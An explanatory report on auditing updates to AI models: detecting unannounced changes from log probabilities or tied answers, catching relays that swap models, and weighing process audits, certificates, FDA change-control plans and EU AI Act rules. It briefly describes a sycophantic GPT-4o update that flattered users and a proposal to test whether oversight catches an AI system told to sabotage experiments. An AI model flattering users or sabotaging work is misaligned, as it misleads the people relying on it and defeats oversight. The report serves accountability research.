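Developers announce many of their updates. The Future Society (2025), in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, analyzed 143 changelog entries that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types and compared each with the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. By this method, 61.1 percent of the updates could increase systemic risk, and 4.8 percent focused on improving safety and security.

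The figure is closer to a count of updates that could be harmful, and so are worth checking, than to a count of harmful ones. The kinds of update that the Future Society wants companies to assess fully include letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet write longer answers, adding web search to Mistral's chatbot and releasing the Gemini app for iPhones. Nobody tested whether these updates made anything more dangerous. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 143 (87 entries would be 60.8 percent and 88 would be 61.5), so they may have been calculated from something other than the number of entries.

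Counting changelog entries misses unannounced updates, just as selecting software changes from the ticket system misses changes made without a ticket. Finding unannounced updates requires testing the live model.

### Detecting an unannounced change

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer, which provides much more information about the model than the token alone.

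Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record these log probabilities. They fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the servers process requests in varying groups. So the method compares averages:

1. Collect a batch of responses at each of two dates and average the log probability of each token.
2. Find how far each token's average moved, and average those distances. If one token moved from −1.2 to −1.5 and another from −2.0 to −1.9, the score is 0.2.
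3. Mix the responses from both dates, split them at random into two groups and calculate the score again. Repeat this many times.
4. If random splits rarely give a score as high as the real one, conclude that something changed.

The test used 290 altered copies of five small models. Given one changed and one unchanged model, the method gave the changed one the higher score 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Asking 100 algebra questions gave 87.8 percent, and the two margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. However, checking a model every hour for a year would cost only 14 cents with the letter "x", compared with $332 with the algebra questions.

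They then watched 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular company, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with public weights. They found none at OpenAI, but they stopped watching in December 2025, so this doesn't contradict Facchini's result for the following September. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

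Only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method that needs only the model's answers. It uses temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most probable token, but for some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the two answers no longer appears.

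The researchers found such prompts for 78 percent of 131 endpoints. In laboratory tests, the method ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 90 percent of the time, and 87 percent of the time when the change was a single step of extra training. They also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirmed that at one of the eight, the host Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

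### False alarms and missed changes

On the tied prompts, a test with only a few tries can mislead. If an unchanged model gives each of two answers half the time, it will give the same answer in all of three tries with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent, and an auditor who expected to see both would wrongly conclude that the model had changed. Ten tries reduce this probability to 0.2 percent. The study used three tries on each of five prompts and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of a chance result on any one prompt.

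Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A test that wrongly reports a change 5 percent of the time produces about 18 false alarms a year if an auditor runs it daily, and 438 if it runs hourly. The researchers who monitored log probabilities hourly therefore reported only very large shifts, so they probably missed some small changes.

Other tests check whether a reseller charges for one model but supplies a cheaper one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because models differ in which items they tend to pick. They compare the reseller's answers with those from a trusted source, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Five such questions and 250 requests were enough for high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, and each audit cost less than 5 cents for the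 models they priced. A reseller that supplied the right model but changed its settings could also fail the test.

A provider that switches models for only some requests is harder to catch. In tests of *API-TAIL* (2026), one request in ten went to a substitute model. With 200 queries, the method detected this between 33 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary endpoints was at most 6.9 percent.

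An alarm also doesn't show what changed or whether it matters. One step of extra training may trigger one without moving any invoice to a different account. The manufacturer's auditor would have to run the test invoices again to find out, and Facchini needed 5,400 calls per model to measure one kind of bias. The alarm could also miss a change, since a provider could shorten a model's answers without affecting the first token.

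A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the test prompt, the letter "x", and return a stored answer. It could also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. The researchers don't claim that OpenAI did this to prevent the testing.

All these methods need reference answers from the model the auditor tested. The auditor has to collect them during the audit, because outsiders may be unable to query that model once the provider has replaced it.

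## Whether auditing the update process could replace auditing each AI version

A customer's test can show that a model has changed only after the new version has started processing the company's invoices. An auditor with access to the developer could check how the developer tests and approves updates before release. If this worked as well as it does for the manufacturer's three-way match, one audit of the process might cover a year of updates.

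Auditing the update process can replace auditing each AI version for claims about how a developer runs its business, such as who can copy a model, but it works badly for claims about what the model will do. Financial auditors carry a test result forward only while the control stays the same, and most model updates change what the auditor tested.

### Can a model meet the conditions for benchmarking?

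Benchmarking lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of an automated control if the general controls work, the control hasn't changed and its data are intact. This is hard to apply to an AI model because even identifying the control is difficult.

Suppose an AI developer's service has a filter that screens requests, a system prompt, a model, and a second filter that screens answers. An auditor who has tested whether the first filter blocks requests for malware knows which component to check for changes. But the model assigns invoices to accounts using the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that it uses for everything else, so nobody can pick out the weights that classify a box of screws as supplies and check only those. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes other researchers' observation that designers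 don't write a model's behavior into its code, and that nobody can yet read that behavior from the code and weights.

A model may also give different answers to the same question. If it puts a particular invoice in the wrong account 5 percent of the time, a single test will usually miss the error, so the auditor needs to run as many tests as for an error-prone clerk.

Showing that nothing has changed is easier, at least from inside the company. The developer can store a hash of the weights, filters, system prompt, routing rules and serving software, and the auditor can compare these with the versions tested. If they all match, the old test results are good evidence about the current service. That evidence can still go out of date if the service uses search results, which change without the developer doing anything, or if users find new jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what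 it normally refuses. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives new jailbreaks as one reason why evidence about a model loses its value quickly.

The hashes help only between updates. Once the developer changes the weights, the auditor is in the same position as the manufacturer's auditor after the price tolerance went from 1 to 5 percent, and the service needs a new test.

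The auditor could rely on the developer's own tests of the new version if they covered the right cases. A developer might test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, makes false statements or flatters users, but it has probably never tested whether the model classifies this manufacturer's new drill press as equipment or as supplies. The manufacturer has to test that itself, however good the developer's process is.

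An inside auditor can check much more easily than an outsider that the version in service is the approved one. Outsiders couldn't confirm this at any of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored, whereas an inside auditor can compare the hashes on the developer's servers. But that check doesn't cover models running on other companies' servers. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have, so the same OpenAI model can give different answers there. Numerical precision can also affect a model's answers. Together AI discloses the precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq doesn't.

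### Why one training run can change every behavior

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its scores on the training examples. Each answer depends on many weights, so an adjustment for one purpose can unintentionally affect other answers.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how training for one behavior can change another. Its politeness score is *a* + *b*, and it flags an invoice with no receipt when its receipt score, *a* − 2*b* + 2, is above zero. Both weights start at 1, so the politeness score is 2, the receipt score is 1, and the model flags the invoice. The developer then trains the model to be more polite, which raises both weights to 2.2. The politeness score rises to 4.4, but the receipt score falls to −0.2, so the model no longer flags missing receipts, even though none of the training examples contained an invoice.

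Anyone could predict this in a model with two weights, but a large model has billions, and nobody knows the formula for its receipt score. Developers can include examples of old tasks in the new training to limit the damage, but they have to run the new version to find out whether that worked.

When a programmer edits the address screen in ordinary software, the auditor can compare the files and confirm that the code for the match hasn't changed. After a model is retrained, comparing the weights shows only that many of them changed. A new system prompt doesn't change the weights, but it can affect almost as much of the model's behavior as retraining, since it is part of the input for every answer.

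Updates change what models can do. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, the Future Society found that updated models were on average 10.2 percent more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3 percent more accurate on mathematical reasoning than at their first release. A test of the first release would have understated what the later versions could do, including for someone with bad intentions.

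### Which claims survive an update

An auditor can test claims about a developer's staff and systems, about a model's capabilities (what it can do), and about its dispositions (what it tends to do). A new version affects them very differently:

| Claim the auditor has tested | After the developer retrains the model |
|---|---|
| Only named staff can copy the weights | Still holds if the new weights go into the same storage |
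| Nobody can release a version alone | Still holds if the release system and its administrators are the same |
| The request filter blocks 98 percent of a set of malware requests | Still holds for that set if the filter is unchanged |
| The model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack | Needs a new test |
| The model doesn't flatter users | Needs a new test |
| The model assigns 95 percent of the manufacturer's invoices correctly | Needs a new test |

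Gomez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about internal audits at AI companies. They rate the loss of value over time as high for audits of models, medium for audits of the surrounding systems, and low for audits of governance, such as who may approve a release. Audits of models also cost the most and delay releases the most. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they fit the pattern in the table.

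Auditors may need to reassess even a security claim when a model improves. Suppose an audit found that only 40 people can copy the model's weights. Improving the model doesn't change that number. But if the new version could help someone build a weapon, it is a more attractive target for theft, and 40 people may be too many to have access. The auditor can carry forward the finding about who has access, but not the conclusion that the security is good enough.

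### The case for auditing the process

Full audits take too long to repeat for every update. The 143 changelog entries that the Future Society analyzed come to about 21 a year for each of the five developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate very loosely in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a limited audit of one AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000 and typically takes a few weeks. Auditing 21 updates this way would cost $6 million to $13 million a year. A large developer could afford that, but at three weeks per audit, one team would need 63 weeks to audit a year's updates.

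Many of the 21 changes wouldn't warrant a full audit, though developers also make changes that never appear in a changelog. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days, which leaves time to audit each one, but outside auditors can't keep up with the smaller updates in between.

A process audit can also cover things that nobody outside the company sees. For example, a customer testing one of Anthropic's finished models would have had little chance of discovering that the company had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Developers also use some models internally before releasing them, and some of these are never released. An auditor who looks only at released versions will miss this internal use.

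The value of a test result depends on how the developer trained and tested the model. A good result means much less if the developer trained the model on the test questions, or ran the test five times and reported the best score. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors could detect such cherry-picking if they had a few months and access to internal records.

Fixing a process also helps more than one version. If an auditor finds that a team can skip its safety tests before a deadline, and the company prevents this, every later release benefits. Finding a bad answer in one model may help only until the next update.

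### The case against, and some replies

The sycophantic GPT-4o update got through OpenAI's whole release process. Supporters of process audits can fairly reply that a good auditor would have noticed the missing test for sycophancy. But the auditor could have noticed it only because OpenAI had already written down that its models shouldn't be sycophantic. If neither the developer nor the auditor has thought of a behavior, neither will notice that a test for it is missing.

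Financial auditing is also an imperfect precedent, because auditors who miss a bad software change may still find the wrong balance when they test the account directly. An auditor who examined only an AI developer's approvals, and never ran the model, would have no similar second check.

Approvals also mean less when AI does most of the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving such code without understanding it is meaningless. They propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a recent piece of work, such as a new training recipe, and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI. If they can't explain the work well enough, they must pause it, along with any release that depends on it, until they can.

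This would make approvals more meaningful, and the oral format makes it hard to bluff. But the answers would still be weak evidence of how the new model will behave. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, because nobody in the industry understands them well enough. An engineer could explain the politeness training perfectly without knowing that it broke the check for receipts.

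Another problem is that most of the records belong to the company. Gomez and colleagues point to the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach but hadn't patched known vulnerabilities. An auditor may catch this kind of failure by testing whether staff carry out the policies, but forged test results are harder to catch.

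The most basic objection is that nobody knows how often a well-run release process lets a bad update through. An auditor could measure this at a particular developer by planting faults. Suppose a small team prepares 22 altered copies of a model for the auditor, some that flatter users and some that invent figures. The auditor then submits them for release without telling the testers which models were altered. If the testers stop all 22, the auditor can be 90 percent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten faults of these kinds (0.9²² ≈ 0.10). Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by other researchers to check whether a company's oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage its experiments.

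Planted faults would be much better evidence than 22 signed release forms. The faults would have to be realistic, because an update process can easily stop a model that flatters everyone in every sentence. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault the auditor thought of planting.

### Proposals that combine process audits with tests

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers:

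| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in policy | Staff who don't follow the documents, undisclosed systems |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
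| 3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels infeasible, but thought both possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

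A level 2 audit would already examine both the update process and the model's behavior. The auditors would read release checklists and interview staff. They would also repeat a sample of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in service. This is much like inspecting 25 change files and re-running the tests for two or three of them.

To deal with later versions, Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine governance, security and release gates once or twice a year. A new model, a training run or a serious incident would trigger a review. Software would continuously monitor the model's answers and the service's settings. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone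 had reviewed the change.

A certificate that lapses is better than a report that customers keep quoting after the model has changed, but it is hard to decide which changes are material. A financial auditor can set a threshold of $3 million and ask whether an error could exceed it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing has no agreed equivalent. If every new prompt suspends the certificate, customers will soon ignore the suspensions. But if only a new base model suspends it, the certificate could stay in force after a change like the GPT-4o update.

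Gomez and colleagues write about internal auditors, who work inside the company and report to its board. They suggest auditing governance and the more stable systems annually, and auditing models every three or six months when something calls for closer attention, such as an incident or an unexpected gain in capability. When something unexpected happens, internal auditors could do a quick review in six to eight weeks. That is fast for an audit, but the sycophantic GPT-4o was live for about five days, so only automated monitoring could have been fast enough.

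Internal auditors can see confidential material with less risk of a leak, and they already know how the company works. Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough to reassure outsiders by themselves. An outside auditor could still use their work. The PCAOB allows this when the audited company's staff are competent and objective.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers in place of vague terms like "material change":

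- **Capability:** a large enough move on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability leads to a full re-evaluation.
- **Drift:** if the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts move too far, the developer updates its documentation.
- **Component:** a change to a filter, system prompt, routing rule or similar part leads to a logged disclosure within a set time.

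They leave open where the thresholds should be. They also warn that developers may learn to keep their models' answers to the chosen prompts stable while answers to other prompts drift, and suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret.

A developer can't apply the capability or drift trigger without testing the new version, so every version still gets a smaller test, even under a scheme meant to avoid repeating the full evaluation. Only the component trigger works from change records alone, and a filter change that the developer forgets to log won't set it off.

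Facchini instead proposes auditing a whole class of models, such as all the successive models from one provider. In Facchini's latest round of tests, the preference for founders from elite universities was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and startup. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could reasonably expect the next model to have the same preference and plan for it.

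But a class audit is better at warning about a flaw than at ruling one out. Suppose four successive models from one developer have all assigned invoices correctly. Even if each new model were an independent draw from the same process, the chance that the next one fails could still be as high as 44 percent (the 90 percent upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.1^(1/4)). The size of a bias is also hard to predict from earlier models. In five of the six models Facchini tested, the preference for elite founders varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 depending on which startup the model was judging.

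Facchini also wants every answer to include a record of the model that produced it, and wants companies to repeat an audit whenever the provider changes the model instead of once a year. The record would immediately show that a model had been replaced, but it might not show a change in how the provider runs the same model. Such a change is one possible reason Claude Fable 5.1's results shifted in Facchini's tests.

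### Rules that already accept later versions

Some existing rules let a company release new versions without a new outside review each time. They differ a lot in how much testing they expect:

| Rule | What gets approved | Within what bounds | Testing of each later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change control plans for US medical devices | A device and a plan for changing it | The changes and methods in the plan | The company's own tests, with pass marks set in advance |
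| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | A high-risk system and changes planned at the first assessment | Changes described in the technical documentation | No new formal assessment, but the system must still comply |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Nothing in advance, but a developer can rely on its assessment of an earlier model | The new model must be no riskier | Lighter tests that compare the two models |
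| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization's system for managing AI | The activities listed on the certificate | Whatever the organization's procedures require |

The medical device rule is the most developed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a device again before its manufacturer significantly changes it. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes along with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make them without another submission.

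FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe each change, how the company will develop and test it, and its risks. For software that detects skin cancer in photographs, the plan might let the company release a version retrained on images from new cameras only if it still detects at least 92 percent of the cancers in a fixed set of test images. The test images must be separate from the training images and should generally come from different clinics, so that a version can't pass just because it was trained on the test images.

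The company also needs a working quality system, which is close to what an accountant would call general controls. For the riskiest devices, the FDA must refuse the plan if the company's manufacturing methods or controls don't meet the agency's requirements. Departing from an approved plan can make a device illegal to sell. So the FDA relies on evidence about the process instead of reviewing each version itself, but that process includes a test of every new version.

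Another FDA rule would be useful for AI audits. Some companies get approval for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved. Otherwise, a long series of small declines, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a large one.

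FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three-part plan. The approach is also spreading to other countries. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued its own guidance for software.

A general-purpose model would fit this scheme badly. The skin cancer software has one job and a measurable error rate, so the company can say in advance what may change and by how much. A chatbot's developer can't list everything its next model will do differently. The FDA hasn't settled how to treat generative AI in medical devices and asked for public comments on the question in August (FDA, 2026). US bank regulators' 2026 guidance on managing the risks of models leaves out generative AI because it is new and changing quickly,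 according to Bodkin and colleagues.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act uses the same basic idea for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Providers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, so there may be no outside auditor. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so there is little practical experience with them.

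A company that builds a high-risk product on somebody else's model may struggle to use Article 43(4), because it can't plan the developer's changes to the model. Facchini notes that the Act requires the company to monitor its product for as long as it is in use, but apparently doesn't require the developer to give notice before changing the underlying model.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future Society, a developer that derives a new model from one it has already assessed does not have to assess the new model from scratch, provided it is no more capable and its safety features are no weaker. The final Code, published in July 2025, calls such models "similarly safe or safer" and has the developer compare them with the earlier model on lightweight benchmarks.

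The Future Society would like to treat updates similarly, with a comprehensive assessment for those that add capabilities and a lighter one, or none, for minor improvements. This makes sense, but somebody has to decide which updates are minor before knowing what they do. OpenAI, for example, expected the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to be a fairly subtle update.

ISO/IEC 42001, under which Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates, is the least closely tied to any particular version. Either company could release many new versions without the certifier testing any of them.

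### Three updates under a combined scheme

Suppose a developer adopts the best parts of these proposals. An outside auditor examines its release process every year and issues a certificate that lists the hashes of the approved version and its test results. The developer logs every change, runs automated tests on each new version, and compares the results with those on the certificate rather than those of the previous version. Every answer carries a version record that covers the model, filters and system prompt.

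The manufacturer has 200 old invoices for which its accountants have agreed on the right account. The certified version gets 190 of them right. The manufacturer reruns the full set whenever the version record changes.

In March, the developer adds a filter that stops the model from revealing people's bank details. The hash of the weights still matches, so the earlier tests of what the model can do without filters are still valid. The developer logs the change, tests the filter on harmful and ordinary requests, and doesn't need a new audit of the model. Anthropic made this kind of update on July 1, 2026, when it redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and the same weights.

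The manufacturer runs its 200 invoices and gets no answer for four of them. All four come from self-employed suppliers who print their bank details on the invoice, and the filter has blocked the whole reply. The developer didn't notice because its tests didn't include any invoices. The manufacturer processes these suppliers' invoices by hand until the developer adjusts the filter in April, after which all 200 invoices get an answer again.

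In June, the developer fine-tunes the model to follow formatting instructions more closely. This changes the weights, so every result about the model's behavior lapses until the new version passes the automatic tests. Its scores on dangerous capabilities are about the same as those on the certificate, and it refuses the same requests, so a full evaluation isn't necessary. The outside auditor repeats a sample of the tests and confirms the results.

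The fine-tuned model gets 189 of the manufacturer's invoices right, one fewer than before, but comparing the answers one by one shows that it corrected seven earlier errors and made eight new ones. In six of those eight, it records the purchase of a machine as supplies, so the manufacturer would charge the machine's whole cost to this year's profit instead of spreading it over the machine's life. The manufacturer decides to stay on the earlier snapshot for now.

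In October, the developer releases a new base model that is much better at programming, which sets off the capability trigger. The developer repeats its full evaluation, and the outside auditor reproduces part of it and plants a few faulty versions to see whether the release team catches them. The earlier audit of who can approve a release still applies because the people and the release system have not changed. The security review only partly applies, because the new model is good enough at finding software flaws that the developer's own policy requires tighter protection of the weights. The auditor has to check that this protection is in place.

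The certificate for the old model remains valid as long as the developer keeps running it unchanged, so the manufacturer can keep using that model while it tests the new one. The manufacturer runs each of the 200 invoices through the new model ten times, because the new model sometimes gives different answers for the same invoice. Then it runs both models side by side for a month and has an accountant review every invoice on which their answers differ.

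That takes longer than some providers allow. In its documentation, Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which would be enough. The host Together AI promises only two or three weeks. A manufacturer using the old model on Together AI might have to switch before the tests are finished or assign its invoices by hand.
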